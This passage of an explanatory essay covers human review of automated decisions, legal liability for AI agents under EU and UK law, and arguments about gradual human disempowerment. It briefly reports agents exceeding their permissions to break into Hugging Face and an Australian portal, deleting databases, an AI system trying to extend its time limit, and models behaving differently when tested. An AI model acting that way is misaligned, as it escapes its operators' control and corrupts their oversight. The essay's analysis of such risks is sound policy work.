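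An organisation needs a similar comparison to learn what its reviewers contribute. It can give a random sample of cases to a second person who doesn't see the score, and investigate every case where the two decisions differ. The second person will also make mistakes, so a difference doesn't prove that the first reviewer was wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside correction rates, reasons and review times, because a high correction rate isn't proof of good oversight.

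### What a real review requires

A reviewer needs to be able to override an automated decision without being penalised for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against letting overrides damage a reviewer's career where managers measure how many cases she completes. If agreeing with the score takes one minute and disagreeing takes twenty, because she has to fill in a form and persuade a supervisor, a reviewer with a daily target will agree. The council could give disputed cases extra time and leave them out of the target.

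She also needs information that didn't come from the score. Reading the claim and writing down a view before seeing the recommendation helps, but only to a degree. Doctors in the dermatology study recorded their own answers first, and when the AI was wrong they still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers. A phone call, an original document or an examination is better, because it can reveal information the software didn't have.

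Reviewers need to spend enough time on each case to review it properly, and a manager can check this from the log. If the median review of a suspension takes 40 seconds and the original documents take three minutes to read, most reviewers aren't reading them. The log should also record what the reviewer did, why, and whether anyone later changed the result. The reason should be specific enough for another official to check, such as "Two addresses; phoned the claimant; second address is her mother's, where she is a carer", rather than just "Agree with score".

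Finally, the affected person must be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* cautions that a small number of appeals doesn't mean people are satisfied, since they may not know the procedure or may be afraid to use it. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal one kind of refusal. At that rate, if 20 of the council's 200 daily suspensions are wrong, it will receive an appeal against only one of them.

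Appeals can also take months, and a claimant who has lost her rent money can't wait that long. The council could keep paying until the appeal is over, then recover the money if it wins. Its letter could read: "Our records show you at two addresses. If you stay at the second one to care for someone, call this number before 14 June. A person who hasn't seen your case before will review it, and your payments will continue until they decide."

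## Assigning legal responsibility

An appeal can restore a claimant's benefit, but someone may still have to compensate her for the weeks she spent without rent money. Assigning responsibility for what an AI system did can fail because nobody can fairly be blamed, or because the blame falls on the person most directly involved, even if that person could have done little to prevent the harm.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

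The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the first failure in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He began with the ordinary rule that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. The maker of a lift can say what each button does. But a system that learns from experience may come to follow rules that nobody wrote or can read, so neither its maker nor its owner can predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harm for which no one is responsible.

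The anthropologist M. C. Elish described the opposite failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. The pilots made mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at handling the aircraft manually at high altitude.

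Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the crash in Tempe. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber's poor oversight had also contributed to the crash.

Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones both involve tracing, the condition that someone understands the system and can accept being held accountable for it. In a responsibility gap, no such person exists. In a moral crumple zone, people hold someone accountable who lacked the understanding or the means to prevent the harm, and overlook others who had both.

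Matthias's argument seems too strong for most of today's agents. Tracing only requires someone to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, not to predict each action. A developer can't say which refund its agent will mishandle, but it knows the agent will mishandle some. If it releases the agent anyway, it has made a choice it can be held responsible for. A responsibility gap remains for kinds of harm nobody had reason to expect, but a law can still require a company to pay for such harm without finding that anyone was to blame.

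### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (paragraph 1). The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse (paragraph 2). The amount of oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting (paragraph 3). The developer can build the safeguards in, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

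The fourth paragraph lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do. The table applies that list to the invented council's fraud score, as if the council were in the EU.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | For the official with the fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that the score can't distinguish a carer from someone with a second home |
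| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Knows that a red "87" may sway him |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knows that 87 is not an 87% chance of fraud |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can keep paying the claimant |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Can stop the software from suspending payments |

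The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can make exceptions for police, border and asylum work. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Clause 4(b) requires little. Wrong recommendations misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial even though they had learned how to evaluate AI output. Article 14 also sets no minimum review time, so an official with 54 seconds per claim could have every ability in the table and no chance to use them.

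For this reason, critics say such rules let the overseer absorb liability. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, includes taking on liability among the roles a person in an automated process may serve. Ben Green had already warned that weak oversight gives an agency a junior official to blame. Article 14 doesn't make the official liable, and the Act's fines fall on companies and other organisations. But once a developer has documented that the official could understand, override and stop the system, the official's employer can more easily argue that the mistake was his. His best defence would be records of how many cases he had that day and how long each took.

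### Which systems Article 14 covers

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas. These include employment, education, credit, public benefits, policing and the courts. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act has no separate legal category for agents. An agent's classification depends on the field it works in, what it does there and whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that answers customers and processes refunds usually isn't.

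A personal agent that shops and sends email therefore falls outside Article 14 in most cases. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones. The personal agent's user isn't a deployer either, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The classification can change with the task, so an employer who used a general-purpose agent to shortlist applicants could take on the developer's duties for a high-risk system.

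Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. The rules will now apply to systems in the eight listed areas from 2 December 2027 and to those in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the oversight rules will suit agents even then, because companies design agents to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues go further, arguing that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways nobody can trace. They also note that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, so developers have had to interpret the requirements for themselves.

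### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Under the directive, software counts as a product, including AI and software that runs in the cloud.

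Its treatment of updates is particularly relevant to agents. Normally a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A court must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules close much of the gap Matthias described, at least for financial compensation, because a company can owe it for behaviour that nobody predicted.

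However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. A family could have a claim if an agent destroyed the only copies of its photographs. Summer Yue probably couldn't have claimed for her deleted emails, even in the EU, because she could recover most of them at no cost. The directive might also not have applied to OpenClaw, because it exempts free, open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business. The deleted databases at PocketOS and Grigorev's course platform held business data, so the directive doesn't cover them either.

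The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it leaves out most of the harm a shopping agent is likely to do, such as accepting store credit or buying the wrong washing machine. The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on AI liability in 2025, and claims for such losses depend mostly on contracts and national law. Britain still relies on a 1987 Act based on the EU's older directive, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers software that people download or use online.

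### An airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its own chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

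Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

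The ruling came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims and whose decisions don't bind courts or even the tribunal itself in later cases. Its reasoning is still persuasive, because a company that speaks to customers through software has chosen that software and profits from it. But the case concerned wrong information from the seller's own system, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when the customer's own agent makes the mistake.

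### One wrong purchase

Suppose a British shopper asks her personal agent for a washing machine to fit a space 50 cm deep. The agent finds one for £389 that is 60 cm deep. The approval screen shows the model, the price and the delivery date. She taps "approve", and the machine that arrives doesn't fit.

The shop has kept its side of the contract, because it delivered the machine it described. She can still cancel, since people who buy goods online in Britain usually have 14 days after delivery to change their minds. If the shop's terms make her pay for the return and collection costs £40, she loses £40 rather than £389. This right is her most useful protection, but it doesn't cover flights, train tickets or hotel rooms for fixed dates. LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* lists easyJet and Trainline among Muse's British partners, so users could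 lose the whole price of some purchases it makes.

Her claim against the company that runs the agent is harder to judge. *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (Media Drum World, 2026) relays WIRED's reporting that Meta now promises "reasonable skill and care" in its British terms for Muse, but accepts that Muse's output can be inaccurate and that it may not complete actions as intended. Reasonable care doesn't guarantee a correct result, but she would probably argue that a careful company would have made the agent check the depth she gave against the product page. Meta could reply that every agent makes such mistakes and that she approved the purchase. No British court has yet decided how well an agent must perform. Media Drum World warns that a user who approves a wrong order may find it harder to blame anyone else.

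Her approval shouldn't settle the matter, in my example or any other, if the screen left out the one fact she needed.

 She agreed to buy that model, but nothing in front of her showed that it was too deep.

Her bank probably owes her nothing, because she authorised the payment. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company share the seller's liability for purchases costing over £100 and up to £30,000. Media Drum World reports that, according to the consumer group Which?, it is not yet known whether this protection, or the card networks' chargeback schemes, would apply to purchases through an AI platform. Even if section 75 applied, it would help her only if the shop had broken the contract or misdescribed the machine.

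| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss in Britain | How settled this is |
|---|---|---|
| The shop sent a different machine | The shop | Settled |
| The shop's own chatbot gave the wrong depth | The shop | Fairly settled |
| A thief used her card details | The bank, apart from up to £35, unless she was grossly negligent | Settled |
| Her agent chose badly and she approved | The user, unless she can show a lack of care by the agent's provider | Unsettled |
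| Her agent bought the machine without asking | The user, the provider or the bank | Unsettled |

The last case is the hardest. If she never consented to the payment, her bank must normally refund it. But the bank could argue that she consented when she gave the agent the means to pay, or it could adopt terms like Wells Fargo's.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld contracts that programs had made on their own, trading digital currency at about 250 times the market price. It did so after asking what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That approach works for software with fixed rules, but a language model that interprets store credit as a refund isn't following a rule that anyone wrote.

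In the United States, 49 states have adopted a model law under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its actions. The customer with the coat therefore probably has to accept her $180 in credit, unless the shop knew that her agent had made a mistake. She could try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but the developer's terms may well exclude the claim, and few people would go to court over $180.

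### What British regulators have done about personal agents

Four regulators share most of the work in Britain. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates finance, the Information Commission (ICO) covers data protection, and Ofcom covers communications. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

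Regulators began with businesses that use agents to deal with customers. In March 2026, the CMA issued guidance telling traders to have people regularly review their agents' work, including their handling of refunds, and to correct problems promptly, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. The same month, the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* invited debate about systems that act on a user's behalf.

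On 30 October the four regulators addressed personal agents in a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). According to Lewis Silkin, the regulators hold deployers responsible under existing law and want businesses to consider how people will know that an agent is acting for them, how it discloses any commercial interest behind a recommendation, who is responsible for mistakes, and how customers can get them corrected.

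DRCF (2026) followed with a letter on 16 November to the Chancellor, two other cabinet ministers and the Minister for AI. The regulators expect companies to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and check later changes to a product against those requirements. They complained that engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore welcomes the letter but criticises the government, which as far as he knows has published no position on agents that use public services for citizens. An agent that makes a wrong benefit claim can do far more damage than one that buys the wrong washing machine, and the claimant has no equivalent of the 14-day right to return a purchase.

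Meta launched Muse in Britain eight days later. CMA (2026) reports that Meta had changed its terms "to make them fairer for consumers" after several weeks of talks. It doesn't list the changes, but says that talks are continuing and that the CMA will review how Muse works in practice. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Media Drum World reports that Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said Meta had declined a joint test in the regulator's sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out financial products. Payne added that such tests take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before. Meta says it has engaged constructively with regulators.

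The CMA also expects an agent's terms to match its marketing and to contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), for example, promises that Muse does the work while "you stay in control", and tells users to review its output. If Meta used that promise to hold users responsible for mistakes they could not realistically have noticed, it would turn them into moral crumple zones. The CMA has the power to stop this because it can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law and order them to compensate customers. The ICO's scheme is weaker because it is voluntary, though Meta must still comply with data protection law.

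In finance, a company may also need authorisation for some of what its agent does. A provider whose agent explains household spending may not need it, but might become a credit broker if an update lets the agent recommend loans, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). A regulated firm stays responsible for its own compliance even when another company supplies the AI. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by agents, and what liability they would take on. The FCA isn't asking for new powers yet, but plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Malcolm writes that the ICO's guidance on agents is due in spring 2027.

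Until then, companies can settle some of these questions between themselves. Legal 500 gives the example of a retailer that is content for an agent to check an order but wants to separately assess a feature that lets the agent request a refund. The companies' contract can specify which changes need the retailer's approval, who keeps which records and who pays for mistakes. The shopper isn't a party to that contract, so she also needs a single place to complain.

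### How Britain treats driverless cars

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility much more clearly for self-driving cars. Before a car can legally drive itself in Great Britain, the government must authorise it, and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must accept responsibility for how it drives. The car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver.

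A person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the user-in-charge commits no offence. They must still insure the car, see that children wear seat belts, and take over if the car signals them to and gives them enough time. A licensed operator must oversee any journey without a user-in-charge. A company can lose its authorisation or pay a penalty if its cars drive badly, and it commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. Under an earlier Act of 2018, people hurt in a crash can claim from the car's insurer, which pays them and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

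Most of the Act is not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said that it aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027, and that companies would be able to run pilot taxi and bus services with no safety driver from spring 2026. The immunity also covers only authorised cars, so a test driver watching an unfinished system, as the Tempe operator was, could still face prosecution.

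### Would the same model suit other systems?

The whole model would be difficult to apply to personal agents. Driving has a public standard, and a witness can usually tell whether a car ran a red light, but whether an agent was wrong to accept store credit depends on what one customer wanted. If the provider were liable for every disappointing result, it would also pay for those caused by users' vague instructions, and would probably pass the cost on to everyone else. Authorisation before launch is also harder for a product that can take on almost any errand and changes with each update.

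The rule about taking over would transfer much better. A user-in-charge becomes responsible again only after a clear request and enough time to respond. By the same principle, an approval prompt would make a user responsible only for what it showed her. The developer would still be responsible for the store credit in an email if the prompt read "Send this email to the shop?", but the user would be responsible if it read "Accept $180 in store credit instead of money?" This would give developers a strong reason to write better prompts.

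Compensating users before settling who is liable could work for small losses. Britain already does something similar for bank-transfer fraud. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse people whom scammers trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost. Such a scheme for agents could give the washing-machine buyer her £40 within days. It would need a test of what counts as an agent's mistake, and some users might take less care if they expected a refund.

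A home robot with a remote operator is closer to a driverless taxi. The robot can injure people, the public has a fair idea of what safe handling looks like, and the company employs the operator and decides what they can see and do. The benefit claimant's case is even stronger. She didn't choose the council's software or give it an instruction it could misinterpret, and the rules on entitlement are public. The council could be liable to her for every wrong suspension, whichever official approved it, and then recover the cost from its software supplier if the score was defective.

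## Checking for loss of control across society

Courts and regulators mostly deal with harm that someone can trace to a particular system. Harm may also come from many systems that each do what their users want. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs. Each person applies for ten, so every employer gets about 100 applications and can read them. Then the applicants start using agents that apply for all 100 jobs. Each employer now gets 1,000 applications and installs software to filter them. There are still only 100 jobs, so the applicants are no better off on average, and no person reads most of their applications.

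Each job applicant has meaningful human control over her own AI agent. It follows her reasons, she understands it, and she can switch it off. But if she switches it off, she will apply for ten jobs while her competitors apply for a hundred. Employers can't easily go back to reading every application either. Nobody chose this outcome, and no single person can change it, so people can lose control of a situation even when each of them controls their own system.

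### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to the economy, the state and culture. They also published the argument at a machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues for a view and doesn't report an experiment.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that companies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. It argues that a more important reason is that these institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers, whose wages also make them customers worth serving. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

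If AI does people's work more cheaply, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them, even if elections continue as before. Companies and states that keep people in charge will tend to lose to those that don't. One institution may not be able to make up for people's loss of influence over another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

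People could lose control of society without any AI system rebelling. In the milder outcome, they stay comfortable but lose their influence over what happens. In the extreme one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems use these resources more profitably.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

The best evidence for the first step comes from states funded largely by oil. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments with oil money depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found this pattern in data from 113 countries. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one.

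States also support many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. That is some evidence that votes and moral beliefs alone can protect people, although pensioners live in countries where most other adults work. The oil research suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on its citizens, but it can't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

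*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how well institutions serve people today. If institutions already serve people badly, the feedback that is supposed to correct them may be weaker than the gradual disempowerment argument assumes. People would then have less influence to lose, but they would also be less able to defend it.

It is also uncertain how far AI will reduce the need for people. In the figures Kulveit and colleagues use, pay for work has stayed at around 60% of the American economy for over a century. But official figures for American businesses show the share declining since about 2000, well before AI agents existed, so a falling share wouldn't by itself mean that AI was the cause.

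In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. They give the example of lorry drivers, who also inspect their vehicles, look after the freight and deal with customers. Software that drives on the motorway leaves much of that work to them.

People who keep their jobs may still lose influence over the work. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, argues that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the assistants shape the teams' judgements and the teams win because they are faster, the work could drift away from what people value even while a person's name is still on it. The study found severe potential for this kind of influence in fewer than one in a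 thousand conversations, but a popular assistant has many millions of them.

### Does competition force everyone to hand over control?

Suppose two lenders each decide a million loan applications a year. The first has a person spend ten minutes on every application, which costs £4 per application at £24 an hour. The second has a person do this for one application in 20, which costs an average of 20p per application. The first lender spends £3.8 million a year more, so it must charge more or earn less. A law that holds both lenders to the same standard removes this disadvantage, except against lenders abroad.

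Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the argument about competition. They write that requiring a person to approve every action usually leads to rubber-stamping or lets a less safe competitor win. But they consider such approval an extreme form of control. People can also use audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, narrow permissions and reversible actions, which are less burdensome and already common in engineering.

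Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies in many industries, including American steamboat operators, meatpackers and mines, competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Among robotaxi companies, Waymo was reputedly the most cautious and has done best, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise closed. These examples show ordinary safeguards working, but they involve accidents that people can see and trace to a company. Their own counterexample is social media, where companies copied TikTok's recommendation feeds, researchers still dispute the harm, and regulators were slow to act. A gradual loss of influence would be even harder to trace than harm from social media.

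Regulators may also lack the means to apply these safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues find that overseeing agents under the EU's AI Act requires technical expertise and investment that governments struggle to provide, and that occasional checks don't suit systems that act continuously. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that sclerosis in the American federal government is an obstacle, but they still prefer better ordinary policymaking to emergency powers. The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since Narayanan and Kapoor call systemic harms such as concentrated power and weakened democracy extremely serious, but unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

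Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out opposition that could slow or reverse the process. People form movements, and expectations alone can change events, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He doesn't assume such reactions will end well, since fear of advanced AI could cause sudden conflict before the technology arrives.

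Some opposition is already visible. Amazon and JPMorgan Chase block outside agents, and California made robotaxi companies answer emergency services faster. But Amazon is protecting its own business, and the state acted on a problem that everyone could see. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipate resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion it would depend on. Competition seems likely to erode human control mainly where each person loses only a little and no organised group has a strong reason to fight the loss.

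### When millions of agents fail together

Suppose ten million households each have a personal agent that makes a serious mistake on average once in 100,000 days, or about 274 years. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 happen each day, and the daily number is nearly always between 70 and 130. A helpline with the capacity to resolve 1,000 cases a day is easily large enough.

Now suppose a faulty update makes all the agents fail on the same day, also once in 100,000 days. The long-run average is still 100 mistakes a day, but ten million arrive at once, and the helpline needs 27 years to deal with them. Someone who knew only the error rate of a single agent couldn't tell the two cases apart.

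CrowdStrike's faulty update caused a failure of this kind, and the San Francisco power cut had a similar effect on Waymo's helpers. A developer can reduce the danger by sending an update to 1% of users first, which limits a bad one to 100,000 households. This works well for crashes, which are obvious within minutes, but less well for an agent that starts accepting store credit, because users may take weeks to notice.

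Buying agents from different companies helps, but perhaps less than people expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of several hundred models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

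### When programs react to each other

In April 2011, a seller on Amazon was asking nearly $23.7 million for a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out why by watching the prices of the two sellers who offered new copies. One seller's program always set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other program set its price at 1.2706 times the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

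0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.27

With one round of price changes a day, the price of a $50 book passes $23 million in 55 days. Both programs followed their owners' instructions exactly. A maximum price in either one would have prevented the problem.

The same kind of feedback did much more damage in the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to a report by two financial regulators, a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and began selling them to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the market's volume, so the first program sold faster.

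The Dow Jones index was down about 1,000 points, or roughly 9%, at its lowest. The futures exchange then paused trading automatically for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Economists still disagree about how much a single large seller contributed to the fall.

The pause supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for automatic shut-offs, since no person could have reacted in time. But the exchange could stop every trader in its market at once, whereas nobody can pause all the personal agents dealing with each other across thousands of shops, banks and email services. Limits within each agent, such as a maximum price or number of messages per hour, therefore matter more for them.

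### Can people still do the work themselves?

People can take back control of a task only if someone still knows how to do it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a bowel examination. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations.

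Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study can't show that lost skill caused the whole difference. The researchers didn't assign patients to the two periods at random. The centres also performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors were much busier and may have hurried. No one tested whether detection recovered with practice.

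Randomised trials with learners give stronger evidence about cause. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 mostly junior programmers after they completed tasks with a software library they had never used. Those given an AI assistant scored 50% on the test, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, the skill they would need to check an AI's code. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write everything.

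*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a larger trial with nearly 1,000 school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. This is weak evidence that they lost skill, because brain activity would probably drop whenever a tool did some of the work.

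These studies measure how well people work without AI on an ordinary day. Taking over in an emergency is harder, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. The results for learners are more worrying for society, because an experienced doctor who gets worse can practise, while someone who never learned the job has no skill to recover. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in training for work that AI may soon do, which could leave a profession short of experts long before AI can replace them.

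*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Sahoo, describes a chain in which institutions delegate more, people lose ability, and eventually nobody can contest the machines' decisions. The trials support the link between delegation and weaker skills, at least for some tasks over short periods, but they don't show that the loss is permanent. Mitchell and colleagues, like Bainbridge, recommend regular practice without the machine. A hospital could do one colonoscopy in five this way and track how many growths its doctors find.

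### When switching off costs too much

Suppose a council's software arranges 4,000 home-care visits a day. Fifty schedulers used to do this, arranging 80 visits each, but after several years only five remain. If the council switches the software off, they can arrange only 400 visits, and 3,600 people get no care that day. An official still has the authority to switch it off, but she will do so only if leaving it on seems likely to do more harm than 3,600 missed visits, so the software could become quite bad before she acts. If the council had kept 25 schedulers, she would still have to accept 2,000 missed visits.

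Something similar happened in the American health system without AI. In February 2024, Change Healthcare, which processed a large share of the country's medical claims, disconnected its systems after hackers broke in. Disconnecting was probably right, but electronic payments took more than three weeks to resume. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 94% of hospitals reported financial harm and 74% reported effects on patient care.

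*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people can keep formal authority after losing real influence. It also cautions that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment, and that a loss of influence is permanent only if no realistic way to restore it remains. People depend completely on electricity, for example, but still regulate the companies that supply it. The important questions are how much of a service could continue without the system and how long replacing the system would take. The council could find out by running one district by hand for a week each year, though it would have to pay for staff it doesn't normally need.

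### Signs to look for by 2030

The International AI Safety Report 2026 defines "loss of control" as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It found that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. The report's assessment of current systems is already out of date, because it came out in February, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal. Those agents exceeded their permissions, but OpenAI could still stop them once it noticed.

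In a gradual loss of control, every AI system may follow its instructions, whereas a system that acts against its operators might hide what it does, copy itself or resist being switched off. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems, without a single defining event. Better security and shutdown tests help with systems that disobey, but do little for the job applicants, whose agents all follow instructions.

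The table suggests signs of both. The warning levels are rough judgements, since no agreed thresholds exist.

| Route | What to measure | Value known in 2026 | Warning by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Share of online spending that agents complete | About 0.2% worldwide, by Bain's estimate | Over 10%, while shops stop serving people directly |
| Slow | How well experts work without AI | Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in the Polish study | Similar falls in several professions that continue despite practice |
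| Slow | Share of an essential service that staff can run by hand | Rarely published | Under half, and falling each year |
| Against operators | Time before anyone notices an agent outside its permissions | About two months in the Australian case | No improvement, or agents that alter their own records |
| Against operators | Attempts to avoid limits or shutdown | Sakana AI's system tried to extend its time limit in testing | An agent in ordinary use that its operator can't stop |
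| Against operators | Whether models behave differently when tested | The International AI Safety Report found that models recognise tests more often | Tests that no longer predict behaviour in use |

The slow signs are harder to interpret. Agents might complete 10% of purchases simply because people like using them, and Kulveit and colleagues list distinguishing useful help from lost influence as an unsolved research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that gradual disempowerment still has no formal framework, even for military systems alone, and may go unnoticed until people have given up authority. Averages can also mislead, because total human influence in a society could stay high while belonging to only a few company owners.

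Researchers can also apply the tracking test for meaningful human control to institutions. When voters or customers clearly want something different, researchers can measure whether the institution changes and whether it takes longer than it used to. For instance, if job applicants and employers all preferred fewer applications, they could agree on a limit of ten per person. If they kept trying to reduce applications and the number kept rising, that would be good evidence that they had lost control.

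The two routes can also combine. A system that acted against its operators would be much harder to stop in a council with five human schedulers than in one with fifty. Measuring has to begin well before 2030, because a hospital that first tests its doctors without AI in 2030 will have no earlier result to compare with.
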